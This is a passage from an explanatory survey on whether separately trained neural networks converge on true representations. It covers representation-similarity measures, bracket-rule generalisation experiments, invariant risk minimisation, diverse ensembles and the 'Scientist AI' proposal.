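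Part of the fall comes from the measure, because ten neighbours are the closest 1% of about 1,000 items but a tiny fraction of 15 million. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items at every dataset size, the overlap was stable. Shi and colleagues also attribute the fall at least partly to this change of scale. In their tests, when the number of pictures increased 64-fold, overlap fell by about 90% between image and language networks, 60% between image networks, and only 4% between language models that differed just in their random seed.

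Short captions also leave out much of what a picture shows. In the study by Koepke's group, more detailed captions raised agreement, but the gains stopped once captions reached 100 to 250 words, when agreement was still well below that between image networks. The group also found that recent language models no longer followed the original upward trend when ranked by tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues for newer models when the captions are informative enough, but that there is much less agreement between image and language networks than between networks of the same kind.

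### Relations and distances

CKA compares the whole arrangement of items using the distances between them, while nearest-neighbour overlap compares only close neighbours and ignores exact distances. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tried to separate these two differences with a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores exact distances. They connected all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that appeared in both trees.

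In the example with five items, the image network's tree links cat–dog, dog–wolf, wolf–car and car–van. The language network's tree links wolf–dog, dog–cat, cat–car and car–van. The two trees share three of their four links. Across the 204 pairs of real networks, the overlap between trees generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did.

You et al. then gave less credit for a shared link or neighbour if the two networks disagreed about the distance. At one strict setting, a 1% difference in distance reduced the credit to about 37%, and less than 6% of the original agreement remained. The rise in agreement with model size also flattened, which is more informative because a stricter test always gives lower scores. They conclude that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

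The tree measure overstates the evidence for global convergence. Every such tree includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi's group found that these links made up about 88% of the links shared by the image and language networks they studied. In the example, all three shared links are of this kind. The only link between the animals and the vehicles, which is the most informative about the overall arrangement, differs between the two networks.

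Shi and colleagues explain much of the dispute by ordering the criteria from strong to weak. If two networks agree on all distances, they must also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on neighbours and trees. But networks can agree on neighbours without agreeing on distances. The proof for the idealised world implies agreement on distances, while most of the evidence from real networks is about neighbours.

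### Networks that predict the effects of actions

Networks that classify pictures don't have to represent how the world changes. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that predict what happens after an action in five simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze or moving a rope. Each system had a fixed image network that encoded camera images and a predictor that learned to forecast the next encoding. The systems shared the same predictor design but used different image networks.

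During training, predictors attached to two image networks, SigLIP and MAE, came to resemble a reference predictor attached to a third, DINOv2. The predictors were usually less alike than the image networks after one pass through the data and often became more alike by the tenth, so their similarity didn't come only from the image networks. Further training didn't steadily increase the similarity. A predictor attached to ResNet, an older image network design, showed no clear convergence.

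Li and colleagues then trained small adapters to connect the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, and used the combined predictor to plan actions.

| First half | Second half | Success in the maze | Success in the wall task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
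| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

The adapters alone can't explain the successful combinations, because two others failed almost completely in the wall task. So some predictors had learned information that others could use about the effects of actions. But all of them had the same design and training goal and were trained in the same simulated worlds, and any of these similarities could have made them alike. The ResNet system also planned badly, so its failure to converge could come from its design or from how poorly it learned the tasks.

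### When agreement is evidence of truth

Agreement is good evidence that the networks are right only if they would probably have disagreed had they been wrong. Suppose two networks answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80% of the time.

| Source of the errors | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 68% | 94% |
| Half from a shared fault | 82% | 86% |
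| All from a shared fault | 100% | 80% |

Separately trained networks agree most often when they make the same errors, which is also when their agreement is the weakest evidence that they are right. If 101 networks are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority answer is almost certain to be right. But if a shared fault makes every network wrong on the same 10% of questions, the majority can't be right more than 90% of the time, however many networks there are.

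Real networks have many possible sources of shared error. Most learn from overlapping collections of internet data, and Koepke and colleagues consider this overlap enough to explain why networks agree about broad categories. Even two collections with no pictures in common could share a bias, such as showing cows mostly on grass. Networks also have similar designs, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preference for human-like systems and the limits of available hardware may make networks more alike.

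A shared simplicity bias can also produce perfect agreement on a wrong answer. In the earlier regression example, every run that started from zero would end at the same wrong weights. Simplicity bias is one of three causes of agreement that Huh and colleagues propose, and it supports inferring truth from agreement only if the truth is simple in the same sense. The second cause, larger networks, supports that inference only if the best solution for the training goal is also the true one. The third, pressure from many tasks, is the best reason to expect truth, provided that the tasks depend on the parts of the world in question.

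Disagreement isn't good evidence of error either. Shi's group trained simple linear networks to reproduce their inputs. Without weight decay or another constraint on the solution, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size met the researchers' standard for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably with 4,096 or more examples. In this case, agreement depended on the training method, and more data could not replace a constraint.

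Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a more basic objection, that similarity doesn't determine what a network represents. They use a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state occurs in response to dogs and also to horses in poor light, does it stand for "dog", or for "dog or badly lit horse"? Two networks that make the same mistake would agree perfectly, so we couldn't tell from their agreement which of the two the state stands for. Landau and Keren recommend studying how the rest of the network uses the state to succeed at a task. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations of different kinds of data align but calls the Platonic explanation unmotivated, partly because the events of the world are not themselves a representation that networks could converge on.

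### The best defence, and how to test it

Defenders can reply that pictures and sentences have very different flaws. A camera's blur, for example, has no counterpart in grammar. So if an image network and a language model group things alike, the obvious common cause is the things themselves. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, make this reply more precise by proposing that networks converge on which attributes each object has. In their model, a representation is a weighted sum of a few attributes, plus distortions from the network's design and noise from limited data.

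This model makes testable predictions. Features extracted from each representation with sparse autoencoders often agreed better between image and language networks than the full representations did. Subtracting each network's average activity, which should remove some of its distortion, also consistently increased agreement. And language models agreed more with text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, about common words than about rare ones. The pattern suggested that noise falls with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word that is four times as common would have half the noise. Noise would be expected to fall this way if the networks were all estimating the same quantity from samples.

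But that quantity could be a fact about the data rather than the world. More text also gives networks a better estimate of a common misconception. Although photographs and captions have different technical flaws, people choose what to photograph and what to mention, so both can reflect the same human habits. The defence makes accidental agreement between image and language networks hard to believe, but it doesn't show that the networks agree because they are right.

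An experiment could separate these explanations by training networks on data that contain a known misleading pattern. Researchers could simulate a farm where cows nearly always stand on grass, generate pictures and captions from it, and train image and language networks separately. They would then test whether both kinds of network group a cow on sand with other cows or with camels on sand. If both group it with the camels, and become more alike as they do so, shared data has led them to agree on a falsehood. In a second version, only the pictures would contain the misleading pattern. If networks converge on the truth, better image networks should move towards the language networks' correct grouping, even though their own training data favour the wrong one.

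Simulated worlds like those in the study by Li and colleagues would allow a more direct test. The simulator records every object's position, so researchers could compare each predictor with the true positions instead of with a reference network. If predictors converge because they are finding the truth, those that become more alike should also get closer to the true state, even when their designs differ. They should also agree on the correct outcome of actions missing from the training data.

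## What makes training more likely to select the true model?

Comparing separately trained networks can reveal a shared mistake but doesn't correct it. Researchers can improve the odds of selecting the true model by changing the training data so that a wrong solution loses its advantage, requiring a rule that works in several environments, or keeping several models instead of choosing one.

### Two rules for brackets

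A string of brackets is properly nested if every closing bracket closes an earlier opening one and no bracket is left open, as in "(()())". Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained transformers to recognise such strings. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could get every training answer right either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the two totals.

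The two rules give different answers for the string "())(". It has two brackets of each kind, but its third bracket has nothing to close. If we add 1 for each opening bracket and subtract 1 for each closing one, the running total is 1, 0, −1, 0. The counting rule requires only that the total end at 0, while the nesting rule also requires that it never fall below 0. The training data contained no string that satisfies only the counting rule. Among strings of 20 brackets, 184,756 have ten of each kind, but only 16,796 of those are properly nested.

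Li and colleagues trained 270 networks that varied in depth, number of attention heads (the parts that select which earlier brackets to use), weight decay and random seed. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the kind they were trained on. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but wrong nesting, which a network that counts should accept and one that checks nesting should reject.

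| Behaviour on the test strings | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted all of them (perfect counting) | 61 | 0 | 5 |
| Rejected at least 90% (close to nesting) | 0 | 15 | 13 |
| Judged by the first bracket | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Something else | 11 | 75 | 72 |

Only three of the 270 networks rejected every test string. Another 18 accepted a test string if it began with an opening bracket. This rule would be right on only about 75% of familiar strings, so these networks must have used something more accurate for those. Li and colleagues suspect that the first-bracket rule was left over from early training and had no visible effect until the networks were tested on unfamiliar strings.

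Weight decay removed the first-bracket rule, and all 60 one-layer networks trained with it learned to count. It favoured nesting in two-layer networks and counting in three-layer networks, so a preference for small weights didn't single out one rule as the simplest. Changing the random seed for only the starting parameters or only the order of the examples could change the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points.

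Someone who already knew that nesting was the right rule could use these results to choose a design. Two layers would be better than one, and a recurrent network would be better still, since every recurrent network the group trained rejected more than 60% of the test strings. Liu's group used prior knowledge in the same way when it gave its orbit networks a context of two positions.

Another option is to train many networks and look inside them for signs of the right rule. Li and colleagues searched the two- and three-layer networks for attention heads that, on familiar strings, separated the positions where the running total was negative from the rest. Of the networks with such a head, 96% rejected more than half of the test strings. About a third of the networks that rejected more than half had no such head. The heads also didn't always cause a network to follow the nesting rule, since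 networks with the most common type of head got better at rejecting the test strings when the researchers disabled the attention patterns. The method is useful because it needs no unfamiliar inputs, but the researchers had to know the nesting rule before they could look for signs of it.

### Examples that make the wrong rule harder

The most direct remedy is to add strings like "())(" to the training data with the correct label. The counting rule then mislabels them, so its loss rises. Kruthoff's 100 six-digit sums worked this way. But someone has to think of the inputs that distinguish the models and know the right answers.

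In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to change which of two rules networks learn, using only strings on which both rules agree. Among equally good solutions, Bayesian learning favors the one with the lower local learning coefficient, λ, and their method relies on this. λ depends on the training data, so making some strings more common could raise λ for the unwanted rule even if that rule never gives a wrong answer. With 200,000 examples, raising that rule's λ by 1 would cut its odds by a factor of about 200,000.

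To find suitable strings, they proceeded as follows:

1. They took some networks that count and some that check nesting.
2. Around each network's parameters they sampled many nearby settings, using gradient descent with added noise and a pull back towards the starting point.
3. For each training string, they measured how its loss varied across these settings together with the average loss. From this they estimated how much λ would change if the string became slightly more common, a quantity they call the string's susceptibility.
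4. They subtracted each string's susceptibility in the nesting networks from its susceptibility in the counting networks.

A string with a large positive difference should raise λ more for counting than for nesting, so adding such strings should favour nesting. Adding strings with a large negative difference should favour counting. The difference gives the best small change to the data only if the two sets of susceptibilities are uncorrelated and equally large, but Wang and Murfet used it as an approximation.

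They applied the method to 1,024 strings and 30 of the networks that Li's group had trained, and two types of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". In "almost equal" strings, such as "))()", the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two, and the running total is below zero at least as often as above it. Both rules reject both types. For each type, Wang and Murfet made a dataset with many more strings of that type and trained 100 networks on it. They also trained 100 networks on the original data.

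| Training data | Average share of test strings rejected | Rules learned |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% | Mostly counting, some nesting |
| More almost-nested strings | 0.4% | Counting in all 100 networks |
| More almost-equal strings | 49.7% | More nesting than with the original data |

If every network followed one of the two rules perfectly, the percentages in the table would be the shares of networks that learned nesting. Many networks fall between the two rules, so the true shares may differ. Still, the data clearly changed what the networks learned, even though both rules fit every training string.

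The method was better at removing the nesting rule than at producing it. With the most favourable data, the networks still accepted about half of the test strings. Wang and Murfet had chosen the almost-equal strings to raise λ for counting, but the improvement came as λ fell for both rules, and fell more for nesting.

The shape of the strings may explain this. Both types have totals that differ by two, so they should be about equally hard for a network that counts. But in an almost-nested string the running total becomes negative only at the end, so a network that checks nesting has little evidence of the violation. In an almost-equal string the running total tends to be negative for much longer, which makes the violation easier to detect. Another reason, Wang and Murfet suggest, is that their theory describes very small changes to the data, whereas they replaced more than a third of the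 negative examples in one dataset and removed about two-thirds of them in the other.

They also applied the approach to a language model with 3 million parameters. They identified the words that most engaged the mechanism the model uses to continue repeated phrases. Giving those words no weight in training almost entirely prevented the mechanism from forming, while multiplying their weight by four made it form sooner.

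Calculating the susceptibilities for the language model took about 500 times as much computation as training it, which is a serious limit. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, partly because a second model could learn to predict the susceptibilities. The estimates would also have to be reliable at that size, and Ji and colleagues found that the standard way of estimating λ in a billion-parameter model could leave the region around the solution.

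Some methods change the data without measuring λ. They train one network, find the examples it gets wrong and give those more weight when training the next. This could help with the cows and camels, because a few cows stand on sand and a network that relies on grass will at first misclassify them. But Yunis (2026) points out in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that the approach fails when the first network makes no mistakes. A network that counts brackets makes no mistakes on the original training data.

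### A rule that works in every environment

Changing conditions often reveal that a rule is wrong. In 2019 Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz proposed using such changes during training, in a method called invariant risk minimisation. Their best-known example uses handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network must tell small digits (0 to 4) from large ones (5 to 9), but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so even perfect recognition of the shapes matches the label only 75% of the time. The colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in another, but only 10% in the test environment.

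Ordinary training pools the two training environments. Colour then predicts the label correctly 85% of the time, and a network that relies on colour can reach a loss of 0.42, compared with 0.56 for one that relies on shape. The network should therefore learn the colour rule and get about 90% of the test labels wrong. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the true rule, shape, would still have the higher loss.

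Invariant risk minimisation divides the network into two parts. The representation φ turns a picture into features, and the classifier *w* turns the features into a prediction. If R_e is the average loss in environment *e*, the objective is to

minimise Σ_e R_e(*w* ∘ φ) over φ and *w*, where *w* must be the best possible classifier for φ in every training environment separately.

Without the condition on *w*, this would be ordinary training. The condition excludes colour because, if φ keeps it, the best classifier is 90% confident in one environment and 80% confident in the other, so no single classifier is best in both. If φ keeps only the shape, the best classifier is 75% confident in both. The designer doesn't have to identify colour as the problem, but does have to supply environments in which colour's reliability changes.

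Lopez-Paz uses a regression example to show how much less accurate the true mechanism can be than the best predictor. A cause *x*₁ produces an outcome *y* = *x*₁ + noise, which in turn produces an effect *x*₂ = *y* + noise, where *x*₁ and both noises have variance 1. The best prediction of *y* gives *x*₁ and *x*₂ equal weights of 0.5 and has a mean squared error of 0.5. The true mechanism uses only *x*₁ and has an error of 1. In a second environment, where only *x*₁ and the noise in *y* change, each to a standard deviation of 0.1, the equal-weights rule has an error of about 0.25 while the true mechanism has an error of 0.01.

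Results on real data were disappointing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in 2021 that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as the methods designed for new environments. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz accepts that there was only limited evidence that invariant risk minimisation was superior. One reason he gives is that a label contains very little information about how a network reached its answer. Another is that the objective is hard to optimise, since every change to φ changes which classifier is best in each environment, so in practice researchers use approximations.

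Training on only a few environments can also fail to expose a wrong rule. Suppose the digits also have a coloured background. In the first environment, the digit's colour is right 90% of the time and the background 80%, and in the second these figures are swapped. If the two clues make independent errors, a network can count how many of them point to a large digit. When both do, the label is "large" 97% of the time in either environment, assuming both labels are equally common. This combination passes the invariance test and is right more often than shape. It fails when both clues become unreliable together, but only a third environment would reveal that.

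Nobody has a general method for choosing environments. Lopez-Paz quotes the philosopher Federica Russo, who wrote that there is "no 'golden recipe'" for selecting them in the social sciences. A 2024 algorithm called XRM tries to discover environments from the data, but it has nothing to find when a clue is equally reliable throughout the data.

Lopez-Paz's December 2026 essay revives the idea for language models. Suppose the training text repeats a million times that the capital of France is Berlin. The statement becomes likely, and a model that repeats it has learned its data well. People would reject the statement if newspapers, encyclopaedias and teachers all contradicted it. Lopez-Paz concludes that we should judge truth by what stays the same across sources and conditions, not by likelihood under one distribution.

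The essay sketches a way to apply this after training. A language model lists perspectives that might change the answer to a question, such as those of different medical specialists. It answers from each perspective, then extracts what the answers have in common. If they have nothing in common, it should decline to answer. The model could also train further on the answers it extracts.

Lopez-Paz expects this to work better than the 2019 method because language models can write out their reasoning. The output "waterbird" doesn't show whether a classifier recognised the bird or the water behind it, but written reasoning might, if it reflects how the model reached its answer. The essay contains no experiments, so this remains a proposal. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that because all the perspectives come from one model, they can expose the effects of wording but not an error found throughout the training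 text. Exposing such an error takes other models, outside documents or experiments.

The main argument against a separate principle of invariance is that enough data would contain every correlation in every environment, making the principle unnecessary. Lopez-Paz replies that the world keeps producing new environments. A second reply, suggested by the coloured digits, is that ordinary training can favour a shortcut even when some of the data contradict it.

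### Keeping several models

Researchers can keep several solutions and see where they disagree, instead of choosing one. Bayesian learning does this in principle. It assigns each model a probability given the data, called the posterior, and averages the models' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the posterior for the bracket data is 70% for counting and 30% for nesting. Both rules accept "(())", so the averaged model accepts it with certainty. Only counting accepts "())(", so the averaged model gives it a 70% chance of being valid. Averaging has therefore identified an input for which the data leave the answer open, although it hasn't identified the true rule.

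For a large network, nobody can list all the solutions and add up their predictions. Sampling methods move through the space of parameters in small steps and are meant to visit each region in proportion to its posterior weight. This fails when good solutions lie in separate basins. Suppose there are 200,000 examples and every path between two basins crosses a ridge where the loss is 0.001 higher. Parameter settings on the ridge then have exp(−200,000 × 0.001), or about 1/10⁸⁷, of the weight of settings at the bottom. A sampler that starts in one basin will practically never reach the other, so it will give far too much weight to the solution it started with.

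Researchers can avoid having to move a network from one solution to another by training several networks from different seeds and averaging their predictions. Each solution appears in this ensemble in proportion to how often training ends there, rather than to its posterior weight. More runs improve the chance of finding the true rule, provided training can reach it at all. If one run in ten finds it, ten runs all miss it 35% of the time, and thirty runs all miss it 4% of the time.

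In 2022, two groups therefore proposed training several networks to disagree with each other. Each network must fit the labelled data, but the networks are also rewarded for giving different answers on unlabelled inputs from new conditions. In the cows and camels example, the unlabelled pictures might include cows on sand. If one network relied on the background, the reward would push another towards using shape, and someone could then check a few pictures to decide which network to use. Yunis objects that the designer may not know in advance what the new conditions will be. The reward may also make the networks disagree on inputs where the data already make the right answer clear.

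### Scientist AI

The most ambitious plan to keep many explanations is the "Scientist AI" proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators. One part of the system is a world model that gives probabilities to theories that could explain the data, and the other part uses those theories to answer questions. The system is meant to make predictions without pursuing goals of its own.

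In the later design, the theories are statements in ordinary language. As *Latent Coherence* (2026) explains, a network called the Predictor estimates how likely statements are to be true, and an Explainer proposes statements that might account for the data. The Predictor can answer a question directly or average over the Explainer's proposals. If its estimates are consistent, both routes give the same result:

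P(X) = Σ_z P(z) × P(X given z),

where the possible explanations *z* exclude one another and cover every case. In the bracket example, let X be the statement that "())(" is valid. Averaging over the two rules gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. If the Predictor's direct answer were 0.9, at least one of its estimates would have to be wrong. Training penalises such inconsistencies, and only the true Bayesian posterior minimises the training objective.

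*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) adds a distinction between what people write and what is true. The training data would record that someone wrote "the capital of France is Berlin", not that Berlin is the capital. The truth of the sentence is then one possible explanation for why the person wrote it, along with any others the Explainer generates. An ordinary language model trained on the same text only has to predict the words.

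The 2026 work also argues that the Predictor converges on the posterior with enough computation. For statements whose truth the data can reveal, its probabilities approach the right values. For statements that nobody can observe directly, the work claims only that the Predictor can correctly determine whether the posterior probability lies within a given range. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes its arguments as "semi-formal". LawZero (2026), the nonprofit that Bengio founded to pursue this research, announced in July that it plans to train and test the core components at scale using computing resources donated by Nvidia.

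Even if these claims hold, a system that converges on the posterior may not find the truth. After any number of recordings of the circular orbit, the correct posterior still gives the gravity-like and spring-like laws the same relative odds as the prior did. A Scientist AI that reported these odds would be better than a network that had settled on one of the laws by chance, because its uncertainty would be justified. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, makes a similarly limited promise that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

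The guarantee also depends on ideal training. The Predictor is a network, and in practice its training will stop at a low loss, before reaching the minimum. Several Predictors could then agree on statements that can be checked against the data but differ on the rest, which is the original problem again. The consistency penalty should narrow the range of possible Predictors, but a set of probabilities can be consistent and still wrong. The interviewer Rob Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory, and fear that it will arrive too late to matter.

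### When every member shares the same bias

An ensemble doesn't help if none of its members has learned the true model. None of the one-layer bracket networks learned the nesting rule, for example. A Scientist AI has the same weakness if its Explainer never generates the true theory, because it then averages over only wrong ones. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem by including every program, but no computer can run it.

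In a 2020 experiment by Shah and others, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, pairing a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to determine the label. Yet according to Yunis, none of the networks used the photographs, and larger networks, regularisation and ensembles didn't change this.

Yunis responded by making the members different on purpose, training networks one after another on these pictures. After each round, Yunis prevented later networks from using the three strongest directions in each of the trained network's weight matrices. In the early rounds, swapping the digits changed nearly every answer, and swapping the photographs changed almost none. In later rounds, swapping the photographs caused errors in more than 60% of cases. These later networks had learned to use the harder clue without being told that it existed. They also made more mistakes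 on ordinary pictures, because cars and trucks are harder to tell apart than 0 and 1.

The method didn't work for larger image networks. Yunis suspects these networks learned the same features again in a rearranged form. Penalising members for having similar internal activity worked better. To test this, Yunis trained networks on one image collection and then trained a linear probe to classify images from another.

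| Source of the features | Accuracy on the new collection |
|---|---|
| One network four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Ensemble with different random seeds | 29.8% |
| Ensemble barred from reusing earlier directions | 30.4% |
| Ensemble penalised for similar activity | 35.7% |

These scores show that the penalised ensemble extracted more useful information, not that any member had the true model. With language models, none of Yunis's methods clearly beat an ensemble whose members differed only in their random seeds. The models' internal activity could become less alike while their predictions stayed much the same.

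Changing the networks' design is another way to avoid a shared bias. Adding more one-layer networks to the bracket ensemble would never have produced one that learned the nesting rule, but adding deeper or recurrent networks would have made this much more likely. These methods make an ensemble more likely to include the true model, but they can't show that it does, since very different networks can still all be wrong.

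### What the designer has to know in advance

The methods differ in how much they ask of the designer.

| Method | What the designer needs | Must the designer know the wrong solution beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding decisive examples | Inputs that separate the solutions, with correct answers | Usually |
| Patterning | Trained networks that follow each rule | Yes |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Environments in which the wrong clue changes and the true rule doesn't | No, but the environments must expose it |
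| Training members to disagree | Unlabelled inputs on which the solutions differ, and a way to judge the answers | No, but someone must recognise it afterwards |
| Blocking earlier members' directions | A way to judge the resulting networks | No, but someone must recognise it afterwards |
| Scientist AI | A source of theories that includes the true one | No |

Patterning requires the most prior knowledge. Wang and Murfet tested networks on strings like "())(" to find ones that followed each rule, so they already had inputs that could distinguish the rules. If they could label those strings, they could have added them to the training data instead. Patterning would be more useful where people can recognise an unwanted mechanism inside a network but can't write examples that rule it out.

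Ensembles require less prior knowledge, because researchers can use disagreement between the networks to choose an experiment. Suppose researchers have only recordings of the circular orbit and train two networks that fit them but disagree as much as possible about other starting points. If the networks happen to learn the gravity-like and spring-like laws, they will disagree about an object released from rest at radius 2. The researchers can then perform that experiment to tell the two laws apart, without having suspected either beforehand. If both networks learned wrong laws, the experiment could at best show that neither fits, and the researchers would still have to find the right one.
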